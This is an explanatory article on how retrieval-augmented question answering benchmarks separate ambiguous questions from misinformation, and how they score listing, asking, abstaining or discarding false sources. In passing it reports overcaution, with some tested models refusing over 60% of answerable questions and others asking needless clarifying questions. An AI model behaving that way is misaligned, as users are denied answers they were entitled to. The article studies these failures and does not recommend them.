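# Ambiguity and Misinformation in Multi-Document Question Answering: How Benchmarks Tell Them Apart and Score the Answers

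## Why can retrieved documents give different answers to one question?

Multi-document question answering is the task of answering a question from several texts. Language models now do this routinely, as when a chatbot with web search draws its answer from a handful of pages. Sometimes the pages disagree because the question has more than one reading, or possible meaning. For example, two people may share a name, and each page may be right about a different person. In other cases, one page is wrong. A good answer includes both facts in the first case and leaves out the error in the second, so the model has to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

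### Retrieval-augmented generation

Answering in this way is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). When a user asks a question, a search component called the retriever compares it with a stored collection of texts and returns the ones that match best. The system puts those texts next to the question in the prompt, the input the language model reads, and the model writes an answer.

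In the original system the collection was Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. The retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and ranked the passages by how closely their numbers matched the question's. The model then read the question together with one passage at a time, and in one of the system's two versions the final score of an answer was a weighted sum:

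p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the top-ranked passages, so if one passage supports 1963 and another supports 1956, the system returns whichever year collects more weight, without processing the two passages together. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes today's standard pipeline, which joins all the retrieved documents into a single prompt. This at least allows the model to compare them. Many newer systems also let the model control the search. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pipelines, where a designer fixes the order of steps in advance, from agents, where the model chooses during the task whether to search, what to search for and how often.

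A language model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can use without any documents. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. This knowledge can fill gaps in the search results. Lewis and colleagues tested their RAG system on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. But parametric knowledge can be incomplete, incorrect or out of date, as Tang and colleagues point out, and retrieved documents can improve accuracy. In the 2020 experiments, the best model without documents had 11 billion parameters and got 36.6% of Natural Questions exactly right, while the RAG system got 44.5% with an answer-writing model of only 400 million parameters.

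A RAG system can get an answer from at least two places, the retrieved documents and the model's memory, and the documents can contradict that memory as well as each other.

### Four documents about Michael Jordan

Suppose a user asks, "In what year was Michael Jordan born?", and the search returns four documents. The example is adapted from the prompts Wang and colleagues wrote for their experiments.

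| Document | Subject | Birth year given | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael Jeffrey Jordan, basketball player, with an NBA career from 1984 to 2003 | 1963 | Supports a valid answer |
| 2 | Michael Irwin Jordan, scientist and professor at Berkeley | 1956 | Supports a valid answer |
| 3 | Michael Jeffrey Jordan, his birthplace, parents and siblings | 1998 | Misinformation document |
| 4 | The basketball player's college years and first seasons in Chicago | None | Noise document |

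An answer is valid if it is true under at least one reading of the question. Both 1963 and 1956 are valid here because the name fits two people. Document 3 is a misinformation document, meaning it contains a false answer. The false answer may come from error, malice or a deliberate change by a benchmark's authors. Document 4 is a noise document, meaning it is irrelevant or does not answer the question.

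The birth years 1963 and 1956 don't conflict because they belong to different people, but 1963 and 1998 do because they are given for the same basketball player. Document 4 shows that 1998 is wrong, since it says the player won a national college championship in 1982 and joined the Chicago Bulls in 1984, both before 1998. A noise document can therefore be useful evidence even though it doesn't contain an answer.

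Two simple rules fail for a model in this position. If it reports every answer it finds, the user gets both valid years but also 1998, with nothing to mark it as false. Reporting only the most common answer doesn't work either, because each year in this example appears in exactly one document, and picking any one of them leaves out at least one valid answer.

Retrieving more documents would not fix the counting rule. The basketball player is far more famous than the professor, so a larger search would probably find more pages with 1963 and leave 1956 with a smaller share. If several websites copied the false page, 1998 could become the most common answer. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when one valid answer had more support than another. They used 200 questions with two valid answers each and only accurate, relevant documents. One answer always had one supporting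 document, while the other had one, two or three. With all the documents in one prompt, the score of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. The researchers attributed this to the model favouring the better-supported answer and omitting the other.

People count sources too. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) selected questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous, searched for them on Google, and had people read up to ten results for each. About 25% of the questions turned up more than one answer. When the annotators had to pick the correct one, their most frequent reason was that most of the results supported it; they also relied on trust in the source and common sense. Counting is more reasonable here than in the Jordan case, since each question should have a single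 right answer. But only 29% of the questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half of the results supported. The 25% figure is also a loose measure of misinformation, because the study counted any difference between answers as a conflict and had only one annotator judge each question.

### Two lines of research

The Jordan example contains an ambiguous question and a false document at the same time. For several years researchers mostly studied these problems apart.

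Work on ambiguous questions goes back to *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which took 14,042 questions from Natural Questions and had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each. Over half of the questions in the development and test portions had more than one. In the training portion the share was 47%, probably because only one annotator worked on each question and missed some answers. Many of the ambiguities are hard to spot before reading about the topic. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out has two plausible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

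Shared names are only one source of ambiguity. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, 23% involved an unclear reference to a person or thing, such as a question about the career statistics of Clay Matthews, a name shared by two American football players. Unclear references to events were more common, at 39%, and some questions fell into several categories. Min and colleagues set the task of returning every plausible answer, each with a version of the question rewritten so that only that answer fits.

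Estimates of how common ambiguity is depend on how finely it is defined. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, object that AmbigQA's annotators, who were instructed to list everything plausible, applied a much finer notion of ambiguity than other datasets use, and did so not very consistently. They used a language model to classify questions as fully specified or underspecified. It classified 16% of the questions in the trivia set TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53% of those in FRAMES, a set of harder multi-step questions. These figures are rough, because the model agreed with human labels only 71% to 77% of the time, but they suggest that ambiguity is widespread in question answering and was not just a product of AmbigQA's instructions.

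A list of answers may not be enough for the person who asked. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, give the example of a question about who ruled France in 1830. Two names are correct, but a reader who sees only the names won't learn that a revolution that year replaced one ruler with the other. ASQA therefore pairs 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA with long answers, averaging about 65 words, that have to include every valid short answer and explain how they relate. A long answer is correct if someone who reads it should be able to answer each interpretation of the original question.

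AmbigQA and ASQA both rely on Wikipedia and treat the differing answers as true. Neither was designed to test whether a model can recognise a false document.

Research on conflicting evidence began with a different worry, that models ignore the text they are given and answer from what they learned in training. To test this, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed the entity swap in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took a question with a known answer and a passage containing that answer, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, date, number or place. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage is edited so that the country declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The desired response was "Taiwan", and a model that answered "Germany" had relied on its parametric knowledge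 instead of the passage.

Longpre and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly before the swap, so that they could attribute any changed answer to the swap. Models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the swapped-in answer more than half the time. They gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on a set of questions about news did so in up to 75%.

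Those models read one passage at a time. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with a model that read 100 passages together. When they replaced the answer in every passage, the model rarely answered from memory, giving the original answer 2.4% of the time on Natural Questions. When they replaced it in a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer, the model gave the original in 52% of cases and the replacement in 25%. They concluded that when documents disagree, parametric knowledge determines which answer the model chooses. Part of the gap may arise because random replacements can be implausible, and the preference for the original weakened when they used more realistic ones.

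The model also relied on very few of its passages. Swapping the answer in the top-ranked quarter of the relevant passages changed the response in about 30% of cases, compared with 8% for a random quarter. The model's confidence did not reliably indicate whether the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues wanted systems to tell users about conflicting answers, and as a first step they trained a separate program to detect conflicts and withhold the answer when it found one.

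The two lines of research nearly contradicted each other over one type of conflict, which Chen and colleagues created from AmbigQA by mixing passages that support different readings of a question. Given one page on the basketball player and one on the professor, a system following AmbigQA should answer with both 1963 and 1956, while a system following Chen and colleagues should not answer at all. Their results also suggest that the two kinds of conflict look different to a detector, since one trained on entity swaps was 98.6% accurate on entity swaps but only 13.6% accurate on the conflicts from AmbigQA.

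Wang and colleagues combined the two problems in RAMDocs, a benchmark whose document sets can contain several valid answers alongside misinformation and noise. They borrowed the entity swap from Longpre and colleagues but treated the swapped answer as an error that the model should leave out. Longpre and colleagues had counted it as correct because the passage was the only evidence provided and they were testing whether the model would follow it.

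### Why benchmarks fix the documents

Many of these benchmarks skip the search and give the model a preselected set of documents, because a wrong answer from a complete RAG system is hard to diagnose. If a system answers 1963 and omits 1956, the model may have failed to use the professor's page, or the search may not have found it. When every model receives the same four documents, a failed search can't be the cause.

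A model's score can depend heavily on which documents it receives. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), a benchmark of questions about different people, places and things with the same name, gave models the same questions with different sets of documents. It scored answers by entity-answer recall, which measures how far each correct answer appears together with the name of the entity it belongs to. GPT-4 scored 0.473 when it received only gold documents, the ones the benchmark marks as containing a correct answer. Adding search results to make five documents lowered the score to 0.358, although every gold document was still there. With five documents straight from the search engine, on average only 1.2 of them gold, the score fell to 0.265, the only figure an ordinary end-to-end test would have reported. Roughly half of the total loss therefore came from distracting text, and the rest from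 the search failing to supply what the model needed.

A model given a fixed set of documents cannot look anything up. A person who doubted the year 1998 would probably run another search, and an agent can do the same, but a benchmark with four fixed documents gives no credit for searching. One compromise is to fix the whole collection and let the model search within it. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, as working this way. Every agent has the same texts available, though two agents may still read different ones.

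Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer directly when their task is just to answer. Retrieved text made them even less likely to ask what the user meant.

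## When is a disagreement ambiguity, and when is it an error?

Two different answers to a question conflict only if they answer the same reading of it and can't both be true, so the first step is to match each answer to a reading. If the answers belong to different readings and each is true under its own, the question is ambiguous and neither source has to be wrong. If the answers do conflict, one source may contain an error, one may be out of date, or the matter may be in dispute.

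In the Michael Jordan example, only 1963 and 1998 fail this check, because the documents give both years for the basketball player. The result depends on the question. If it asked for the player's occupation, "basketball player" and "businessman" could both be right.

This check compares the answers only with each other, so it can reveal a conflict but can't prove that every answer is true. If the professor's page wrongly gave 1965, no other document would contradict it, and the result would look exactly like ordinary ambiguity, with two people and one birth year each.

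### Two definitions that seem to disagree

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements among web search results by asking whether "a single person can reasonably agree with all of them". If so, the answers are compatible, and the paper calls them complementary information. For example, "CI" in police work can mean "confidential informant" or "circle inspector", and a person can accept both meanings.

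*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous when it has valid answers that can't all be true under a single reading. Its main example is "What is the capital of Georgia?" The answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state.

Answers to an ambiguous question are therefore compatible under Cattan and colleagues' definition but incompatible under Lee and colleagues', because only the first allows a different interpretation of the question for each answer. The person Cattan and colleagues imagine can agree that Tbilisi is the capital of the country of Georgia and Atlanta is the capital of the state. Lee and colleagues hold the interpretation fixed, and neither Georgia has both capitals. Both groups would accept Tbilisi and Atlanta as right answers.

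Lee and colleagues' definition follows from the two-step check. If Tbilisi and Atlanta are both valid answers but can't both be true under the same reading, they must be true under different ones, so the question has at least two readings. This argument works only for valid answers. The basketball player can't have been born in both 1963 and 1998, but that doesn't make a question about him ambiguous, because one of the years is wrong. A model working from search results isn't told which answers are valid, so it has to deal with possible errors before it can use this definition. Cattan and colleagues' test can be applied to any answers found in the documents, but when answers fail it, the model still has to determine whether the cause is differing opinions, outdated information or misinformation.

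Other researchers use the word "conflict" for both ambiguity and error. *Who's Who* (2024) presents questions about people and things that share a name, such as a US president, a Belgian-born inventor and a jazz trombonist all called George Washington, and describes the differing answers as knowledge conflicts. *ConflictRAG* (2026) likewise treats the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA as containing a subtler kind of conflict. When such work reports a high rate of "conflict", every source may be right on many of the questions counted.

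### Different answers to a single reading

Answers can also differ without any ambiguity or error. "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" all correctly describe where the Colosseum is, at different levels of detail. Lee and colleagues argue that earlier methods often mistook this kind of variety for ambiguity. They built QUIREQA, a benchmark with 4,703 questions and four classes, to train and test systems on the difference, and published a detector called ARCHIVE with it.

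| Class | Example | What defines it | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-detectable ambiguity | "who sings this" | The wording is garbled, incomplete or missing a reference | 1,512 |
| Knowledge-dependent ambiguity | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | The wording is fine, but different readings have conflicting answers | 737 |
| Closed unambiguity | "Where is the Colosseum?" | The answers describe one fact or a limited set | 1,458 |
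| Open unambiguity | "How should I organize my desk?" | One reading has an unlimited number of compatible answers | 996 |

Two of the authors labelled 150 questions independently and agreed on 88% of them.

Part of QUIREQA comes from AmbigNQ, the dataset that Min and colleagues created for AmbigQA. Lee and colleagues took 2,000 of its questions, removed 321 whose answers change over time, and checked the remaining 1,679 by hand. They changed the label of 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous, and of only 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous. Since 414 of the 1,679 ended up in the ambiguous classes, about 605 must have been labeled ambiguous originally, and roughly a third of those lost the label.

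The changes came from a rule that answers share a reading if a single response can include both without making either one incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. Under this rule, the filming locations of the second *Pirates of the Caribbean* film form a single list. A mountain peak, a state and a country are all correct answers to where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and the band and its vocalist are both correct answers to who sings "Crazy Little Thing Called Love". But when *The Simpsons* first aired stayed ambiguous, because it appeared as a short cartoon in April 1987 and as a prime-time show in December 1989, and each date is wrong for the other reading.

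Lee and colleagues also left out questions whose readings all have the same answer. If two people called Michael Jordan were born in the same year, "What year was Michael Jordan born?" would have two readings, but a system could answer it without knowing which person the user meant.

A system has to check whether the documents are about the same person before it compares their answers. QUIREQA labels "What does Billy Preston play?" as ambiguous because one Billy Preston is a basketball player and another is a musician who plays the piano. One man could do both, so comparing "basketball" with "piano" doesn't reveal the ambiguity.

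### Answers that depend on time, place or opinion

Some questions leave out a date or a place that affects the answer. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) found this in roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. In its data, *American Horror Story* has 9 seasons if the question is asked in September 2017 and 10 if it is asked in September 2019. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. If the date or place counts as part of how the question is read, all of these answers are valid.

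However, people tend to assume that a question is about the present, while they usually have no similar default for place. Zhang and Choi note that annotators of earlier datasets gave the current answer to time-dependent questions but often rejected place-dependent ones as ambiguous, because they couldn't agree on which place to assume.

A benchmark that assumes questions are about the present treats an outdated answer as an error, while one that doesn't can treat the same disagreement as ambiguity. Cattan and colleagues found sources giving 35, 37 and 38 as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, and classed the disagreement as a conflict caused by outdated information. Zhang and Choi's approach would attach a date to the question and accept the figure that was right on that date. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding most such questions.

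Contested questions can have incompatible answers even when no document contains a clear factual error. Cattan and colleagues class "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" as a conflict of opinion. "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" is harder to classify. In their example, one source reports that fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs in a few small studies, while another advises people with diabetes against it. A reader could reconcile these sources by splitting the question, since fasting might help some patients and be dangerous for others. Cattan and colleagues treated it as one question with conflicting answers, but they classed "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" as complementary because the answer depends on the city.

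Both decisions are defensible, but each depends heavily on the choice of readings. Adding enough conditions can turn almost any conflict into ambiguity. A new reading is more convincing when the sources discuss different cases, such as traffic in different cities, than when a reader invents it to make the disagreement disappear. Automatic classifiers also have trouble here. The one in *ConflictRAG* had an F1 score of 0.685 on conflicts of opinion, compared with 0.823 on temporal conflicts and 0.798 on factual ones. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. *ConflictRAG* attributes the lower score to the unclear boundary between fact and opinion.

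### When the documents cannot decide

A model can match an answer to an interpretation of the question only if the text contains enough detail. When Cattan and colleagues looked up "When did Toyota first come?", the short search previews gave dates such as 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seemed to contradict each other. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different parts of Toyota's history, including its divisions and first car releases.

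Sometimes a document has too little detail to show whether a disagreement is ambiguity or error. The false document about Michael Jordan clearly describes the basketball player because it includes his middle name and his parents' names. If it said only "Michael Jordan was born in 1998," it could be a false statement about him or a true one about an American football player of the same name, who was born in Cincinnati in January 1998. A model can't classify the sentence without knowing which man it describes. A user given only the answer "1998" would have the same problem.

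Even when two documents clearly describe the same person, they may not show which one is wrong. A birth year of 1998 is easy to reject because the player won a college championship in 1982. But if the false document had given 1964, he would have been 18 that spring, a normal age for a first-year student, and nothing else in the four documents would favour 1963. The worked example in Wang and colleagues' prompt doesn't solve this problem. It rejects 1998 because Document 1 gives 1963, but one could equally reject 1963 because Document 3 gives 1998.

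Real errors can also be close to the truth. In one of Cattan and colleagues' examples, a source gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of *Prison Break*'s fifth season. According to another source, the season premiered on 4 April and ended on 30 May. The annotators classed the later date as misinformation, although a generous reader might argue that the whole season had been released only after its last episode aired.

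### What other clues can settle

When the documents' contents don't settle a conflict, a model can use the number, reliability, and age of the sources supporting each answer, along with information from its training.

Agreement between sources is useful evidence for an answer if they reached it independently and are discussing the same reading. But sources may copy each other. *Data Fusion* (2015), a work on combining information from multiple databases, gives an example in which two sources copy a third, so their three matching entries provide little more evidence than one. Copying is hard to detect because accurate sources also match each other. Shared mistakes are a better sign of copying, since independent sources are less likely to make the same ones, but using them requires some idea of which entries are wrong.

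Language models can treat repetition as independent support. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about fictional people and things, each attributed to a fictional source. Most models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when two social media accounts supported the same answer in separate tables, every model preferred that answer to the government's. The average shift was 34 points with two accounts, 30 when one account's table was repeated, and only 6 when a single table named both accounts. The effect seems to come mainly from repeating the text.

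A source's reputation can make its answer more likely to be true, but Schuster and colleagues stress that no ranking of sources works in every context. They cite an early study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although newspapers generally rank above individuals. Reputation can also help separate a dispute among experts from a disagreement caused by one bad page. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents as equally reliable, so it can't make this distinction.

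Signs of quality can also mislead. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models on workplace conversations in which sources gave different estimates. A source that disagreed with all the others had more influence when it described a plausible method, and still more when it added valid statistics. When the added statistics were impossible, this second increase was about 74% as large. One example was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. Each model identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when it reviewed the claim on its own. Telling the models to check the statistics didn't solve the problem, because those that became more sceptical of impossible figures also trusted valid ones less.

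Publication dates are more useful for facts that change, such as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, than for a fixed fact like a birth year, since a new page can repeat an old error. Models may still favour whatever looks recent. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and Chen added artificial publication dates to search results, and all seven models they tested moved passages with newer dates up the ranking.

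It also matters what a date refers to. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. Each version had a timestamp for the text and a separate collection date, which records when someone downloaded the page, not how current its contents are. The researchers asked about a date after both versions existed, then swapped only the collection dates, so that the older version's collection date matched the date in the question. Accuracy fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five openly available models, and instructions to ignore collection dates didn't prevent large losses. The more capable GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 largely avoided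 this mistake on the Wikipedia pages.

Parametric knowledge can help a model choose between conflicting documents. A model that has stored the basketball player's birth year could choose 1963 over 1964. But models store less about obscure subjects, and parametric knowledge is a poor way to find missing readings. When Wang and colleagues prompted three models to list every correct answer to ambiguous questions without documents, the models produced the full set without any of the listed wrong answers in at most 4.3% of cases.

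Memory can also be wrong, and a strong disagreement between memory and a document doesn't show which to trust. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain why with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities. When the two give different answers:

P(document right | evidence) / P(memory right | evidence) = [P(document right) / P(memory right)] × [P(evidence | document right) / P(evidence | memory right)]

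The first ratio on the right is the prior, which reflects how often each source is correct in conflicts of this kind. Suppose documents are correct three times as often as memory, so the prior is 3. If the model finds evidence that is six times as likely when memory is correct, the odds fall to 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and memory becomes the better choice. The size of the disagreement can't change the odds if it tends to be the same whichever source is wrong, because the evidence ratio is then 1.

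Pham and Tran gave Llama 3.1 8B false information and measured how much its predictions changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.375 when the model could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 when it couldn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Always trusting memory wouldn't have worked, because another model, Qwen3.5-35B, answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly without any documents. On questions it could answer from memory, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time after reading false information.

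## How should a model answer in each case?

Before a benchmark can grade answers based on conflicting documents, someone has to decide what a good answer looks like. Cattan and colleagues defined five conflict types, four for different reasons why sources disagree and one for sources that agree. They gave each type an expected behaviour, a style of response meant to approximate how a person would usually handle it.

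| Conflict type | Example question | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | "When did the Titanic set sail?" | Answer directly, without raising doubts or other viewpoints |
| Complementary information | "Who has the biggest airport?" | Combine the valid answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?" | Report the debate and summarise the views neutrally |
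| Outdated information | "How many exoplanets have been discovered?" | Prefer the newest information; mentioning older figures is optional |
| Misinformation | "When did season 5 of prison break come out?" | Disregard the false source and answer from reliable ones |

A response can repeat its sources accurately and still break these rules. Cattan and colleagues give a bad and a good response to a question about how many people have been on the International Space Station. The bad one gives 258 as of May 2022 and adds that other sources put the figure above 260, as if the sources disagreed. The good one gives 279 as of March 2024, then mentions 258 and 244 as older figures, with their dates.

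Each question in the CONFLICTS benchmark has one conflict type, but the Michael Jordan question needs two of the behaviours at once. A model should give both 1963 and 1956 and disregard 1998, for example: "The basketball player Michael Jordan was born in 1963, and the Berkeley professor Michael I. Jordan in 1956."

### Four ways to handle an ambiguous question

A model that finds several readings of a question can list every answer with its entity, answer only the most likely reading, ask the user a clarifying question, or abstain. Cattan and colleagues prescribe a combined answer because they wanted one general approach for all conflict types. They had not found that asking works worse.

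In AmbigDocs, Lee and colleagues also favour listing. Their ideal is a complete answer, which gives every valid answer with the name of its entity. They consider merged answers the most problematic, because giving several answers without keeping the entities apart can confuse or mislead. For example, "Michael Jordan was born in 1963 or 1956" contains two correct years, but a reader could easily think that one man's birth year is uncertain.

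Lee and colleagues don't rank the other three incomplete answers: naming some of the entities with their answers, giving one answer without saying whom it is about, and giving no answer. They say the order depends on the question and on how prominent each entity is. If nearly everyone who types "Michael Jordan" means the basketball player, "1963" alone can be more useful than no answer. If two equally obscure people share a name, a year alone would be about as likely to refer to the wrong person as the right one.

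A model that answers only the most likely reading can at least say which one it chose. "1963, for the basketball player" is only a few words longer than "1963", and it lets someone who meant the professor notice the mismatch. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) studied what happens when systems that turn plain-language requests into database queries leave this out. One request was for the average rental price per day of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. Both calculations fit the request, but a user who sees only one number can't tell which was used.

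Xu and colleagues gave four models 204 requests with an open choice of this kind. Their prompt told the models to state their assumptions and supply queries for other interpretations, but the models mentioned the choice in only 38% to 70% of cases. They returned both results in 15% to 58% of the cases where they could compute each one separately. When a model left out an interpretation, it could usually compute it on request, so the main problem was reporting, not ability. Su and Cardie similarly found that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it directly anyway.

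Models that list readings can instead give too many invalid answers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to write up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. The training rewarded it for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and penalised extra answers to clear ones. On ambiguous questions about short passages, the model found 78.1% of the valid answers, but only 53.5% of the answers it gave were valid, and only 40.7% were valid on clear questions. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, extra plausible readings are better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. When documents are unreliable, a model that readily invents readings could also explain away a false answer by assigning it to one of them.

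*RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), treats abstaining as correct when the documents contain a clear ambiguity or contradiction. The researchers start with a question that a model can answer, then alter the question or the text. One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version mentions only "the company", and the text now includes a sentence about the Dutch East India Company. A model should refuse and give ambiguity as the reason. It should also refuse if the text reports a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. A model should answer if the uncertainty is slight enough for a competent model to resolve.

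A refusal would count as an incomplete answer in AmbigDocs, so the two benchmarks reward different behaviour in similar situations. Refusing is easier to defend in the company example than in the Jordan one, because the altered text gives a date only for the British company. But a model could still report that date and name the company, which would be more useful than refusing. Models can also refuse far too often, and some that Muhamed and colleagues tested refused over 60% of the questions they could have answered.

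### How much is a second reading worth?

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, express the choice between guessing, listing and asking as a formula:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the penalties for asking a question (α) and for each word (β) are in the same units. If listing another reading adds *m* words and raises expected accuracy by δ points, it is worthwhile when β × *m* is less than δ. Asking is better than answering directly when α is less than the accuracy gained by asking.

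Suppose 90% of people who ask for Michael Jordan's birth year mean the basketball player and 10% mean the professor. The model has both years and could add the ten-word sentence "The Berkeley professor Michael I. Jordan was born in 1956."

| Response | Expected accuracy | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the player's year only | 90 | None |
| Give both years with names | 100 | 10β, for ten more words |
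| Ask which man the user means, then answer | 100 | α, for one question |
| Abstain | 0 | None |

The extra sentence adds 10 points of accuracy and subtracts 10β, where β is the penalty in points for each word the user has to read. Naming the professor is therefore worthwhile only if β is below 1. If the two readings were equally likely, the sentence would add 50 points and be worthwhile for any β below 5.

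Asking loses fewer points than listing a second interpretation only if α is less than 10β. At a penalty of 0.1 points per word, the extra ten-word sentence loses 1 point, and it is hard to see how the penalty for making the user read a question and type a reply could be smaller. But listing loses more points as the number of interpretations grows. If the penalty for a question is 5 points and each additional interpretation takes ten words, listing five additional interpretations loses as many points as asking, and listing more than five loses more.

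The formula doesn't penalise a wrong answer beyond the lost accuracy, so it never favours abstaining. If a wrong answer instead does *H* points of harm, giving only the player's year is worth 90 − 0.1*H*. Abstaining is then better only if *H* is above 900, which is nine times the benefit of a right answer. If the two readings are equally likely, abstaining is better than guessing whenever the harm exceeds the benefit. Listing both years avoids this risk if the model has both right.

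The right penalties for long answers and follow-up questions depend on the user and the device. A long list is awkward to hear from a voice assistant, but someone at a desk may prefer it to answering follow-up questions. Berant and colleagues found that even strong models mostly failed to adapt when the prompt stated the penalties. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on simulated conversations with different penalties did adapt, and it achieved higher accuracy with lower penalties.

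### When does asking beat listing?

Recent comparisons favour listing an answer for each reading over asking a clarifying question when there are only a few readings with short answers. Saparina and Lapata's listing model scored 83.0 out of 100 for similarity to the reference answers, against 75.1 for an earlier model trained to ask clarifying questions. The two systems used different underlying models, so the gap may not come entirely from listing. In simulated conversations about database requests, Xu and colleagues found that answering each reading took 35.0 to 40.8 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may be better when there are more than five readings.

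Asking too readily can also make a conversation worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models talk to a simulated user who had one reading of the question in mind and revealed details only when a model asked about them or assumed something wrong. On questions from AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling it to ask whenever it noticed ambiguity lowered this to 0.28, but conversations grew from an average of 1.90 turns to 4.20, and accuracy fell from 63.47% to 59.80%. The number of times the model asked about something it had already covered also rose, from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation.

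The same instruction worked better for requests to draw charts from data. The share of conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question rose from 19.90% to 29.63%, while the average length grew only from 1.83 to 2.30 turns. Wrong assumptions had been more common on this task, at 1.16 per conversation, so there was more to gain from asking. Dutta and colleagues also refined a prompt by looking for recurring mistakes in a random sample of conversations, and it did better still on both tasks. On AmbigQA, 39.49% of conversations with this prompt were free of these problems, compared with 31.84% without guidance. Their experiments compared asking with assuming and did not test listing.

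Another reason not to ask first is that the user may be able to correct an answer afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called REVOIR on this idea. REVOIR generates several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would reply to a question, and estimates how much the reply would improve the final answer. It asks only if this improvement, minus a penalty for the extra exchange, makes asking better than answering now. When the user can correct an answer, answering also reveals what they meant, so asking first often adds nothing.

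The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, using simulated users. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. More reasoning did not substitute for REVOIR, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when it reasoned at length without it.

The simulated users could tell when an answer didn't fit what they meant, but real users often can't. Someone who wants the professor's birth year and reads "1963" has no reason to object, because they don't know the right year. Relying on users to correct the model is therefore much safer if the answer names the person it describes.

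### Should a model mention a source it rejects?

When a source contains misinformation, Cattan and colleagues expect the model to leave that source out. In their example of a bad response, about *Prison Break*, the model gives the correct premiere date, 4 April 2017, but adds that the season was released on 30 May. The response reconciles the two sources by presenting the error as a second fact.

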